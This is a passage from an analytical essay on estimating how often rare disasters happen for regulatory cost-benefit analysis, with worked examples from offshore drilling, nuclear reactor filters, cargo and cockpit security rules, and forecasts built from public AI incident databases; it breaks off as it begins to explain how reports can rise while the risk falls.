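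Almost none of the estimated benefit came from preventing spills. BSEE assumed that the rule would reduce spill risk by 1 percent, which was worth $23 million over ten years, according to Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future. BSEE acknowledged that this understated the environmental benefit. Over $1 billion came from a provision that let companies pressure-test blowout preventers every two weeks instead of every week. That exceeded the cost of the other provisions, which was $698 million according to the magazine, presumably after discounting.

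If 1 percent of the risk was worth $23 million, BSEE's expected loss from spills was about $2.3 billion over ten years. Without the savings from testing, the rule would have had to prevent $698 million of that loss, or 30 percent. This is almost the same requirement as in 2010, but the savings meant that BSEE no longer had to defend it. Those savings came from testing fortnightly instead of weekly, which increases the average time that a fault goes unnoticed from 3.5 days to 7.

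The Trump administration reopened the rule in 2017. Krupnick and Echarte (2018), in *The 2016 Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Rule*, repeated BSEE's analysis and found that keeping the rule was worth $65 million more than BSEE had estimated, because companies had already paid some one-time costs that repeal would not refund. The net benefit was $512 million to $598 million over ten years, depending on the discount rate (Resources for the Future's *The Obama Administration’s Offshore Drilling Safety Rule*). The savings to industry alone exceeded the costs by more than $500 million, so the result did not depend on any forecast of blowouts.

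BSEE's 2019 revision kept most of the 2016 rule but relaxed some requirements. Less frequent testing of blowout preventers accounted for $919 million of the savings over ten years, according to *Trump Administration Pulls Punches in Drilling Safety Rollback*, by the watchdog group POGO. POGO compared this with BP's $67 billion in costs and wrote that the cost of such a disaster had apparently played no part in the analysis. Weighing the savings against that cost also requires an estimate of how likely a disaster is. At the 2010 estimate of $631 million a year, a 15 percent increase in the blowout rate would cancel the savings. If the estimate instead assumed one disaster in 165 years, the rate would have to rise by 93 percent.

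In August 2023, under President Biden, BSEE tightened some requirements again. Companies had to start investigating a blowout preventer failure within 90 days and send BSEE the qualifications of the outside experts who certify the equipment. In February 2026 BSEE proposed extending the deadline to 120 days and letting companies keep the qualifications on file unless it asked for them (Federal Register 2026). It estimated savings of $434,412 over ten years and, because it expected no harm to safety, subtracted nothing for increased risk.

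The proposal would save about $43,000 a year. At the 2010 estimate of the blowout rate, an increase of one part in 14,500 would cancel that saving. At a rate of one disaster in 165 years, it would take an increase of one part in 2,300. No one could detect a change that small from accident records, so BSEE's expectation rests on engineering judgment. That judgment may well be right about duplicate paperwork, but it is less obviously right about a month's delay in finding out why a blowout preventer failed.

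The Department of the Interior has since proposed loosening its 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). A rate from the Gulf would be a poor guide there because sea ice and distance make a blowout harder to contain. Companies have also drilled too few wells in the Arctic to calculate a useful rate from those wells alone.

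## Nuclear reactors: calculated rates against counted accidents

The offshore drilling regulator took its accident rate from a single blowout. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually calculates its rates instead, because most types of reactor have never had the accident it wants to prevent. In 2012, when its staff considered whether 31 reactors needed filters to limit radioactive releases, they assumed one core damage accident per 50,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for a year, and core damage means the fuel overheats and starts to melt.

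No accident record is long enough to confirm a rate that low. By the rule of three, confirming it would take 150,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 375 years for a world fleet of about 400 reactors.

### Building a rate from its parts

Probabilistic risk assessment splits a rare accident into steps that happen often enough to measure. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a power cut, and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safeguard and traces it back to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it.

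Suppose that an invented plant loses grid power once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. It has two diesel generators, and either can keep the fuel cool. The fault tree for one generator has three branches: it fails to start (2 percent), stops while running (2 percent) or is out for repair (1 percent). Any of these is enough, so the analyst adds them and gets about 5 percent. The fuel melts only if both generators fail and the crew does not restore power before the batteries run down, which happens one time in ten. All these things have to go wrong together, so the analyst multiplies:

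0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per reactor-year

That is one accident in 100,000 reactor-years. A full assessment does this for many initial faults and adds up the results.

The second 0.05 is correct only if the generators fail independently. Two generators of the same make may have the same faulty part, burn the same bad fuel or suffer from the same mechanic's mistake. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, the probability of losing both is

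0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² = 0.0070

The common cause raises the probability that both generators fail from 0.0025 to about 0.007. This multiplies the accident rate by 2.8, to one in about 36,000 reactor-years. A common cause also makes extra equipment less useful. A third generator would cut the accident rate by 95 percent if failures were independent, but by only 28 percent if the common cause can disable all three.

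At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake cut the grid power and the resulting tsunami flooded the generators. The cores of three of the six reactors melted. Suppose that once in 10,000 years, a flood at the invented plant cuts the grid power and ruins every generator, and that the crew restores power in time in half of those cases. This path adds 0.00005 per reactor-year, more than the rest of the tree. An analyst who did not think of the flood would underestimate the rate by nearly two thirds.

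The filter study allowed for some of this. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Evaluation* attributed 80 percent of core damage accidents to external hazards such as earthquakes. Its event tree started with damaged fuel and traced the effects on the containment, the strong structure around the reactor. Steam and gas can burst the containment unless a vent relieves the pressure, and molten fuel can melt through its steel liner unless a portable pump supplies water.

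The staff assumed that a hand-operated vent and the pump would each fail 30 percent of the time. They also assumed that if the vent stayed shut, heat and radiation would keep workers from connecting the pump. In most types of accident, the probability of losing both was therefore 30 percent, compared with 9 percent if the failures were independent. A vent with a disk that bursts by itself under pressure would fail only 0.1 percent of the time, so a shut vent would rarely keep workers from connecting the pump.

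### The value of a filter

The 31 reactors had Mark I or Mark II containments, and Fukushima's damaged reactors were Mark I. The owners of the 31 reactors were already installing more reliable vents. NRC's *Evaluation of Options* compared two further steps, either making the vents strong enough to work after core damage or doing that and adding a filter.

The filter would reduce the expected radiation dose to everyone within 50 miles from 10.2 to 2.0 rem per reactor-year. NRC valued each rem avoided at $2,000. With 25 years of operation left and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit per reactor was

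8.2 × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) / 0.03 = $288,000

which the staff rounded to $290,000. The fraction equals 17.6, the present value of $1 a year for 25 years. The table shows all the averted losses, in thousands of dollars per reactor, at the staff's central accident rate and at a rate ten times higher:

| | Filtered vent, one accident in 50,000 reactor-years | Filtered vent, one in 5,000 | Unfiltered vent, one in 50,000 | Unfiltered vent, one in 5,000 |
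|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 290 | 2,900 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Workers' health | 19 | 190 | 11 | 110 |
| Property outside the plant | 600 | 6,000 | 348 | 3,480 |
| Property at the plant | 430 | 4,300 | 268 | 2,680 |
| Cost | 16,127 | 16,127 | 2,027 | 2,027 |
| Net benefit | −14,788 | −2,737 | −1,250 | +5,743 |

(The staff's own table gives the first total as −14,778, which is an addition error.)

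At the central rate, the filter cost 12 times as much as the losses it averted. It would break even if there were one accident in about 4,200 reactor-years, or if it saved $46 billion per accident at the central rate. The staff's figures imply a saving of about $3.8 billion per accident. For comparison, the staff put the losses from Hurricane Andrew at around $45 billion and from Hurricane Katrina at around $125 billion.

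The filter failed the test even at the higher accident rate, which was ten times the average. The staff said this rate roughly matched the 95 percent confidence level, but it was close to the 99th percentile. In their Monte Carlo simulation, the accident rate followed a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail, and its 95th percentile was ten times the median. The average of this distribution is 2.7 times the median, so the 95th percentile is only 3.8 times the average.

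The filter passed, by $353,000 per reactor, only if NRC also doubled the value of an avoided rem to $4,000, which it was considering.

The staff also considered a much worse accident, with $33 billion in losses outside the plant. This raised the filter's benefit to about $14.9 million, still less than its cost. The $33 billion came from a simulation in which operators vented unfiltered gas from the chamber around the reactor, bypassing the pool of water that traps much of the radioactive material. The staff estimated losses of $1.9 billion if the containment failed without any venting. The $33 billion figure therefore reflects the danger of venting in the wrong way more than the danger of leaving the plants as they were.

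### Why the staff recommended filters anyway

The staff acknowledged that the numbers alone did not justify filters but recommended them for other reasons. The Mark I containment was likely to fail once the fuel melted. NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) put the probability at about 75 percent for the Mark I plant it examined. Operators would be less reluctant to vent if they knew a filter would catch most of the radioactive material. According to the staff's slides for the commissioners, 38 of 44 boiling water reactors abroad had filters or commitments to install them.

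The calculation also left out accidents involving several reactors at one site, although 23 of the 31 reactors shared a site with at least one other. Including them would not have changed the result. Even if every accident spread to three reactors and the filters averted three times the loss, the benefit would be about $4 million per reactor. The staff put no numbers on their other reasons, so nobody could check whether those reasons together were worth the remaining $12 million.

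In March 2013 the commissioners ordered vents that would work after core damage and gave the staff a year to study filtering, with a final rule due by March 2017 (NRC 2013). Chairman Allison Macfarlane was the only commissioner who supported the staff's recommendation, according to *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation* by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear. The vents the commissioners ordered also failed the cost-benefit test at the central accident rate, though by much less than the filters did.

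Two years later the staff changed their minds. *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (Satorius, 2015) reported to the commissioners that a more detailed risk assessment had produced a lower rate of core damage from long power cuts. The assessment also showed that pumping in water from outside would often protect the containment without a filter. An individual's risk of dying of cancer was already less than a tenth of the limit in the NRC's safety goals. But those goals concern deaths, so a plant could meet them even if an accident would contaminate billions of dollars' worth of land.

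### Counting accidents instead

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, three accidents have destroyed reactor cores at large plants: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima, which counts here as one accident. That is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, 7.5 times the rate the NRC's staff assumed. The exact 95 percent interval runs from one in 2,300 to one in 32,000. If the staff's rate had applied to every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents would have been 0.8 percent.

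The staff's rate was for US plants with post-Fukushima improvements, so comparing it with the worldwide rate is not quite fair. But even the worldwide rate would not have justified the filters by itself, because it would raise the averted loss to only $10 million per reactor, and the filters cost $16 million.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled a larger count of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and measured each by its cost in dollars. For accidents costing more than $20 million, they estimated a current rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one a year worldwide. They also calculated how long it would take for the chance of a very large loss to reach 50 percent.

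If that takes T years, the yearly rate is ln(2)/T, or 0.693/T. The table converts their results into average intervals, and into rates for a fleet of 400 reactors:

| Loss at least as large as | 50% chance within | Average interval | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 10 years | 14 years | 5,800 |
| Chernobyl | 27 years | 39 years | 15,600 |
| Fukushima | 50 years | 72 years | 28,900 |

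No reactor accident on the scale of Three Mile Island is known to have happened since the paper appeared in April 2015. At the paper's rate, there was a 45 percent chance of having none in that time, so this is hardly evidence against the rate.

### When the average loss keeps rising

The two approaches also differ on the size of losses. For accidents after Three Mile Island, Wheatley and his co-authors fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x is

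P(loss > x) = (minimum loss / x)^α

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, and the estimated α was 0.55. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as the record gets longer.

The arithmetic is easier with α = 0.5 and a minimum loss of $20 million. In a record of n accidents, the largest loss is typically around the size that one accident in n exceeds, which is $20 million × n². Dividing it by n shows how much that single accident adds to the average:

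| Accidents in the record | Typical largest loss | What it adds to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 100 | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| 1,000 | $20 trillion | $20 billion |

In this example, a longer record has more chances to include an enormous accident, even though accidents don't become more dangerous over time. An analyst who multiplies the accident rate by the average loss so far will usually underestimate the future loss, and occasionally overestimate it badly just after a disaster.

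Real losses have a limit, so an analyst can set a maximum, which makes the average finite. With α = 0.5, the average is the square root of the product of the minimum and maximum losses. Raising the maximum from $200 billion to $2 trillion raises the average from $2 billion to $6.3 billion. The estimate therefore depends on a maximum that no one has observed.

Fukushima caused about 60 percent of the total damage in the 174 accidents. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) calculates that a share that large corresponds to an α of 0.4 in a pure Pareto distribution. It concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", outliers too large even for the heavy-tailed curve that fits the rest, and suggests that a radiation release above some threshold can turn into a runaway disaster.

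### Do old accidents describe present plants?

The main objection to counting is that many of the accidents happened at plants unlike those running today. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment, and operators everywhere changed their equipment and training after each disaster. The list also counts a breakdown that costs $20 million the same as a meltdown.

Current statistical estimates partly account for changes in plant safety since the 1970s. Wheatley and his co-authors let the accident rate per plant change over time and found that it dropped significantly after Chernobyl. In an earlier count, in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), the rate also fell, from 3.6 incidents a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to slightly more than 2 a year since.

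Accident counts can't show whether the improvements made after Fukushima have reduced risk until many more years have passed. The calculated rate in a risk assessment can fall as soon as the improvements are made, whether or not they work as planned.

The objection to combining different events is harder to answer. Small accidents are common enough to give a reliable overall rate, but the forecast of disasters depends on the tail of the curve. If the largest accidents have their own runaway mechanism, small accidents are weak evidence of how often it starts, just as small oil spills were weak evidence about blowouts.

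### Near misses as evidence

NRC also uses evidence from events that did not cause core damage. In NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts calculate how much closer real equipment failures and other events brought US plants to core damage. An equipment fault counts as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million.

Several of the precursors that NRC listed for 2024 were faults in emergency diesel generators. One was an oil leak at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, listed at 195 days. Suppose that one of the two generators in the invented plant was unable to run for that long without anyone noticing. With independent failures, the accident rate during that time would be 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.0002 per year, compared with the usual 0.00001. The added probability of core damage is

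(0.0002 − 0.00001) × 195/365 = 0.0001

This is a hundred times the threshold. Real plants have more backup systems than this one, so the increase is usually much smaller.

Analysts take the failure and its duration from the record, and the other probabilities from the event tree. The method gives them far more events to learn from than the few meltdowns, and NRC uses the results to improve its plant models and check whether its safety programs work. But a precursor calculation has the same gaps as the model behind it, so if the tree leaves out a flood that ruins both generators, the calculation will too. NRC publishes the results every year, and released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June.

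Two executive orders from 2025 could change how NRC values the accidents it forecasts. One, issued by President Trump in February, requires independent agencies, including NRC, to submit significant rules to OIRA for review. OIRA reviewers apply Circular A-4, and NRC's staff tested the circular's 7 percent discount rate in 2012. That rate reduces the filter's averted losses from $1.34 million to about $0.90 million per reactor.

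In May, Executive Order 14300 directed NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. It also directed NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer. In the 2015 analysis, most of the cancer risk came from long-term exposure to low doses. If NRC stopped counting those doses, the filter could lose most of its estimated public health benefit, which made up 22 percent of its total benefit. Estimated property losses could also fall, because people could return to contaminated land sooner.

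## Security rules: asking how many attacks must be prevented

The NRC could calculate an accident rate from how often generators and vents fail. Nobody has comparable data on terrorists, and a rule against terrorism may concern a kind of attack that has happened once or never. An agency that cannot defend any rate can use break-even analysis to calculate how many events a rule must prevent for its benefits to equal its costs.

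The offshore drilling regulator started from a blowout rate and solved for the share of blowouts that its rule had to prevent. An agency without a rate can assume the share and solve for the rate. If a rule costs C a year, each event causes a loss L, and the rule prevents a share r of events, then the rule pays for itself if, without it, events would happen at least this many times a year:

break-even frequency = C / (r × L)

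Suppose a country requires luggage scanners at its ferry terminals, at a cost of $50 million a year. A small bomb would cause $200 million in losses, and one that sank a crowded ferry would cause $10 billion.

| Share of attacks prevented | Break-even frequency, $200 million loss | Break-even frequency, $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | One in 4 years | One in 200 years |
| 50% | One in 2 years | One in 100 years |
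| 10% | Five in 2 years | One in 20 years |

The table shows what someone has to believe about ferry bombings to think the scanners are worth their cost. It doesn't forecast bombings, so readers still have to judge whether that belief is plausible. Most would reject a rate of five bombings every two years in a country that has never had one, but a rate of one sinking in 100 years is much harder to judge.

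### Cargo data and three kinds of attack

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used the method for its "10+2" rule on sea cargo. Under CBP's *Importer Security Filing and Additional Carrier Requirements* (2008), importers had to file ten items about each shipment, such as its country of origin, generally 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. Shipping companies had to provide two more: a plan of where each container sat on the ship and messages tracking its movements. CBP wanted the data to help it identify containers that might hold a weapon.

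CBP wrote that limited data and an incomplete understanding of terrorist risks prevented it from estimating how much the rule would reduce them. It took the losses from published studies of three events: a real 12-day shutdown of the West Coast ports, a hypothetical biological attack and a hypothetical nuclear attack on a major city. The rule would cost between $890 million and $6.6 billion a year at a 3 percent discount rate. Dividing these costs by the number of attacks that CBP said the rule must prevent gives the approximate loss it assumed for each:

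| Event | Implied loss | Rule must prevent, at the low cost | Rule must prevent, at the high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port shutdown | $1.5 billion | One in 2 years | One in 3 months |
| Biological attack | $44 billion | One in 50 years | One in 7 years |
| Nuclear attack | $400 billion | One in 500 years | One in 60 years |

These figures count only prevented attacks. If the data helped CBP stop only one nuclear attack in ten, terrorists would have to be on course to carry out one every 6 to 50 years for the rule to break even. CBP said it could not determine whether the rule would achieve the necessary reduction.

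CBP used a single loss figure for each event, so the range for each event comes entirely from the cost of the rule. For the high cost, CBP assumed that the filing deadlines would delay cargo by one to three days. It thought the low cost much more likely, because it was giving importers a year to adapt.

CBP also assumed that the rule would reduce the risk of only one kind of attack at a time, which makes the test too strict if the data would help against several. Suppose that the rule prevented one port shutdown in 10 years, one biological attack in 100 and one nuclear attack in 1,000. None of these would be enough by itself, even at the low cost, but the benefits add up:

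$1.5 billion / 10 + $44 billion / 100 + $400 billion / 1,000 = $990 million a year

This is more than the low cost of $890 million.

The method is less useful for choosing between versions of a rule. Requiring only the shipping companies' two items would have cost $2 million to $11 million a year, and would have broken even by preventing one nuclear attack every 40,000 to 200,000 years. CBP rejected this version because it expected less benefit from it and because it did not meet the requirements of a 2006 law. The full rule cost at least 400 times as much, so it had to prevent at least 400 times as many attacks to do as well per dollar, and CBP's figures are not enough to determine whether it would.

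GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2010) found that the assessment generally followed OMB's guidance, which allows break-even analysis when an agency cannot quantify benefits. The auditors wanted a fuller analysis of the uncertain inputs to show more clearly when the benefits would justify the costs.

The share of attacks prevented was still unknown years later. By 2015, importers were filing data for about 99 percent of shipments bound for the United States. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) reports that CBP cited this high compliance as its reason for not evaluating the program's effectiveness. CBP's scoring system had found contraband more often than random inspections in 11 of 12 quarters, but the system also used other information, so GAO could not isolate the effect of the importers' data.

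In less than three months in 2010, officers used the new plans to find 1,050 containers that were missing from ships' cargo lists. GAO suggested counting such finds. The counts would at least show whether the data revealed anything, though finding an undeclared container does not mean an attack was prevented.

### A second barrier to the flight deck

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FAA required airlines to strengthen flight deck doors, but pilots still have to open them for meals and lavatory breaks. In 2018 Congress ordered the FAA to require a second barrier on new passenger airplanes to slow an attacker long enough for the crew to close the door. The FAA published the final rule in the Federal Register (2023).

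The FAA took its loss from a study of what the 2001 attacks cost New York City. Updated to 2021 dollars, damage and lost earnings came to $38.86 billion. The FAA added 2,763 deaths at $11.8 million each, for a total of $71.46 billion, and halved it to get the loss from a single airplane, $35.73 billion. The barriers would cost $236.5 million over fifty years, discounted at 7 percent. The FAA assumed that they would stop every attack and divided one figure by the other:

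$236.5 million / $35.73 billion = 0.66%

It called this the annual probability of an attack at which the rule would break even, equivalent to one attack in 151 years. But the cost covers fifty years, so the result cannot be an annual probability. One commenter pointed this out and suggested using the annualized cost instead:

$20.3 million / $35.73 billion = 0.057%

That is one attack in about 1,760 years. The FAA rejected the correction and repeated that 0.66 percent a year means one attack in 151 years, which is true but doesn't answer the objection. When another commenter mistook the $236.5 million for a yearly cost, the FAA explained that it was the total for the whole period, as the first commenter had pointed out.

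The commenter's figure is too favorable to the barriers, because it assumes that they protect the whole fleet from the start. Only new airplanes need them, and the FAA expected the US fleet to become fully equipped over about 25 years. If the equipped share rises evenly over that time, the fifty years of protection, discounted at 7 percent, are worth about the same as 6.6 undiscounted years with every airplane equipped. The break-even frequency is then

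$236.5 million / (6.6 × $35.73 billion) = 0.10% a year

or one attack in about 1,000 years. So the FAA's mistake made its own rule look more than six times as hard to justify as it was.

Assuming perfect effectiveness, by contrast, lowers the break-even frequency. If the barriers stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the break-even frequency would be one attack in 500 years, and if they stopped 15 percent, one in 150. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Secondary Cockpit Barriers for Airline Aircraft*, a working group suggested that barriers might be unnecessary on small airplanes that fly only short routes. On a flight where the pilots never open the door, a barrier costs the same but prevents nothing. The FAA included these airplanes anyway because it found no size limit that would separate short flights from long ones.

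Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost‐Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, tried to estimate the benefits directly by evaluating the barriers together with the other layers of security an attacker has to get past. Their method resembles the NRC's event trees, but the probabilities are much less certain. In a later note to the FAA's advisers, they assumed that passenger screening would stop 15 percent of attacks, while another study put the figure at 50 percent. The FAA declined to estimate the benefits, citing this gap and the fact that such an attack had happened only once.

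Analysts can still compare measures against the same attack without knowing its frequency or cost, since both cancel out. Stewart and Mueller estimate that barriers on all US airplanes would cost $13.5 million a year and that air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights, cost $1.2 billion. The marshals would therefore have to prevent 89 times as many attacks as the barriers to be worth as much per dollar. They examined a plan to install the barriers, double the $22 million budget for arming pilots and cut spending on marshals by 75 percent. The plan would save about $865 million a year.

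### Choosing a large enough disaster

The obvious criticism of break-even analysis is that an agency can make almost any rule pass by assuming a large enough loss. If CBP assumed that an attack would cause a loss of $100 trillion, its rule would pay for itself even at its highest cost by preventing one attack in 15,000 years, and nobody could show that it would prevent fewer. CBP acknowledged that its results were "highly sensitive to the chosen incident scenarios".

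One remedy is to present several scenarios, as CBP did. The FAA presented only one, based on the two airplanes that destroyed the World Trade Center, although terrorists hijacked four that day and the crashes of the other two killed far fewer people. If an attack killed 150 people on board and nobody on the ground, the lives lost would be valued at about $1.8 billion, and the barriers would have to prevent one attack about every 50 years instead of one every 1,000 years.

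A table of scenarios can still mislead, because worse attacks seem to justify a rule more easily. A loss ten times as large cuts the break-even frequency to a tenth, but attacks of that size should also be rarer. If losses follow the Pareto distribution from the nuclear accident studies with an exponent of 1.5, attacks at least ten times as costly are about 32 (10^1.5) times as rare, so the larger scenario is harder to defend. With an exponent of 0.5, they are only about three times as rare, so the larger scenario is easier to defend. An agency that relies on its worst scenario therefore needs an argument about how quickly frequency falls with size.

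Another remedy is for the agency to state a plausible range for the frequency before it calculates the break-even point. Suppose that security experts put the frequency of an attack like the FAA's between one in 100 and one in 10,000 years, and consider each tenfold step equally likely. There is then a 50 percent chance that attacks are frequent enough for a perfect barrier to pay for itself. The average of this range is higher than its midpoint, because the high frequencies contribute most:

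(0.01 − 0.0001) / ln(100) = 0.00215 a year

At a rate of one attack in 465 years, a perfect barrier is worth about twice its cost on average, and one that stopped only 47 percent of attacks would break even. The experts may be wrong, but readers can see the experts' assumptions and substitute their own range.

An agency can also compare the break-even frequency with past events. Terrorists did not shut down the West Coast ports in the seven years between September 2001 and CBP's rule. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the frequency of such shutdowns is 3/7, or 0.43 a year. CBP's rule would have had to prevent 0.59 a year even at its lowest cost, so port shutdowns alone could not justify it.

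The same comparison doesn't help with the rarer attacks. The FAA reported that nobody had breached a flight deck since 2001, but 22 years without a breach rule out only frequencies above about one breach every 7 years. The break-even frequency is far lower, at one every 1,000 years.

### Attackers who adapt

A steady rate is a reasonable assumption for derailments, because causes such as broken rails don't adapt to new regulations. Terrorists choose their targets and can change their plans when defenses change, so a past rate describes how often they succeeded against the old defenses. The record since 2001 reflects stronger cockpit doors and other new security measures, but we can't tell from it whether hijackers stopped trying, failed before they reached the door or chose different targets.

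The break-even estimate of one attack in 1,000 years assumes that attacks are like accidents, so that equipping half the fleet with barriers prevents half of them. But if attackers can tell which airplanes have barriers, they can choose one without a barrier. The barriers would then prevent no attacks until airlines had retired the last unequipped airplane, and the break-even frequency would rise to one attack in about 320 years.

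Even this assumes that attackers ignore foreign airlines, which the rule does not cover. The FAA estimated that once US airlines were fully equipped, 35 percent of the passenger airplanes flown by US airlines and the foreign airlines it regulates would still lack a barrier. Canada's aviation regulator was also concerned that putting the barrier in place would signal that the door was about to open. The FAA replied that existing procedures could already give a similar signal.

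An analyst can include this shift in the formula. If a share d of the attacks that a rule prevents happen elsewhere with the same loss, then

break-even frequency = C / (r × (1 − d) × L)

Suppose that the ferry scanners stop half of the attacks that would sink a ship, but 60 percent of the attackers they stop bomb a train instead and cause the same loss. The break-even frequency then rises from one attack in 100 years to one in 40. Some attackers will give up, though. A rule can deter them without anyone finding a bomb, so a lack of discoveries doesn't prove that the rule has failed.

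Anyone forecasting the deliberate misuse of a technology has the same difficulty. The past rate depended on what the technology could do, who had access to it and which defenses were in place, and all of these can change quickly. One successful attack can also teach others how to repeat it, so misuse may cluster even after a long quiet period.

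## Public AI incident databases: counts without a known exposure

To forecast AI incidents the way PHMSA forecast derailments, an analyst needs the number of past incidents and the exposure over which they happened. Public databases provide a count, mostly from news reports. For most uses of AI, nobody outside the companies knows the exposure.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an old one. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that just 123 named contributors had sent in 84 percent of the database's 5,866 submissions.

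The OECD's automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news articles about the same event, then uses language models to sort the groups into incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which plausibly could have, and unrelated news. The software processes four days of news at a time, so a lawsuit filed months after an incident may become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three cases remained.

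The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to label the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of risk and severity. Because it collects no incidents of its own, it cannot be used to confirm the database's count, but it does show what kinds of incidents make up that count. In its data, malicious actors account for 35 percent of all incidents but 57 percent of those reported in 2025.

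TechRound (2026) reported that the news site Cybernews had found 346 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362, up from 233 in 2024. Editors keep adding incidents from past years, so neither figure is final. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026 and has averaged more than 300 in recent months, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That average is about ten times the AI Incident Database's monthly rate.

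Finding the total for 2026 takes some arithmetic, because editors number incidents in the order they add them. They had reached number 1361 by the end of January, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. By mid-November the newest on the home page was number 1828, which involved AI agents that a testing firm was running. The editors had therefore added 467 incidents in nine and a half months, but many of these happened before 2026. Atherton's list for May to July gives the dates. Of the first 122 incidents, 72 happened in 2026 and 37 in 2025. If the same share applies to all 467, the database contains

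467 × 72/122 = 276

incidents from 2026 so far. This is a rough estimate, because the share probably rises during the year.

### A forecast of 1,900 incidents in 2030

In late 2025, a team won an AI forecasting hackathon by predicting that the AI Incident Database's annual total would grow 6 to 11 times within five years. The team used Poisson regression, which assumes that each year's count follows a Poisson distribution whose average changes over time. Growth had sped up around 2021, so the team let the slope change there. Without its refinements, the model is

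ln(expected incidents in year t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)

Until 2021 the last term is zero and the expected count is multiplied by e^b every year. After 2021 it is multiplied by e^(b + c). The team also let the curve bend slightly and gave recent years more weight. Its median forecast grows by about 44.5 percent a year, which corresponds to a b + c of 0.37:

302 incidents in 2025 × 1.445^5 = 1,902 incidents in 2030

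The data for 2025 was incomplete, so the team divided the count by the share of a year's incidents that the database usually had by that month. If the share were 80 percent, for example, 240 incidents would become 300. This adjusts for the missing months but not for incidents that editors discover a year later, such as the 37 from 2025 in Atherton's list.

The team ran Monte Carlo simulations that varied the fitted curve and the growth from year to year, which gave a 90 percent prediction interval of about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents for 2030. Dividing by 215 gives the advertised increase of 6 to 11 times. The team called 215 the figure for 2025, but its table lists 215 for 2024 and a forecast of 302 for 2025. The increase is 4 to 8 times from that forecast, and 3.5 to 7 times from the 362 incidents that Stanford counted.

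The team tested the model by pretending not to know the totals for 2022 to 2024 and forecasting each from earlier years. The table adds the two years since:

| Year | Forecast | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (test) | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 (test) | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 (test) | 204 | 215 |
| 2025 | 302 | 346 to 362 |
| 2026 | 438 | About 276 by mid-November |

The forecast was too low in all four completed years. For 2025, part of the gap may come from different data, since Stanford also counted more incidents than the team did for 2024. In the tests, the model missed by an average of 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simpler method that scaled up the average of the previous three years. The simpler method was closer in 2022 and 2023 but predicted only 160 incidents for 2024.

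The tests provide little evidence about whether the intervals are reliable. The team adjusted the intervals' width until they contained all three test years, so those years are not an independent check. Even without that adjustment, intervals that were right only 70 percent of the time would have had a 34 percent chance of containing all three years. The interval for 2030 also looks too narrow. Its width is 0.66 times the median forecast, while the average for the one-year-ahead intervals was 1.68 times, even though a forecast five years ahead should be less certain. The 2030 interval implies that growth will almost certainly average between 33 and 53 percent a year.

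The count for 2026 is still too incomplete to judge the forecast. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, noted that by October 2025 the year's incidents had passed the 2024 total. If the count was then just over 233, it later rose by up to 55 percent to 362. The same increase would raise the 2026 figure of 276 to 429, close to the forecast of 438.

The forecast was less accurate on types of incident. It predicted that malicious actors would account for 76 of 302 incidents in 2025, or 25 percent, down from 39 percent the year before. In MIT's tracker, the share is 57 percent. One reason for the gap is that the team blended its estimates with the assumption that all seven risk types were equally common, which pulls each share toward 14 percent.

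The team acknowledged that it was forecasting recorded incidents, not harm, and that one person had compiled half the reports. Its forecast therefore depends on how much time a few people spend on the database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new incidents for August to October 2025, about 34 a month. Since August 2026, editors have added about 60 a month. At least 15 of the incidents they added between May and July concern Kosovo, because Atherton had gone back through its local news. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

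### How reports can double while the risk falls

The number of reported incidents is a product of three things:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported

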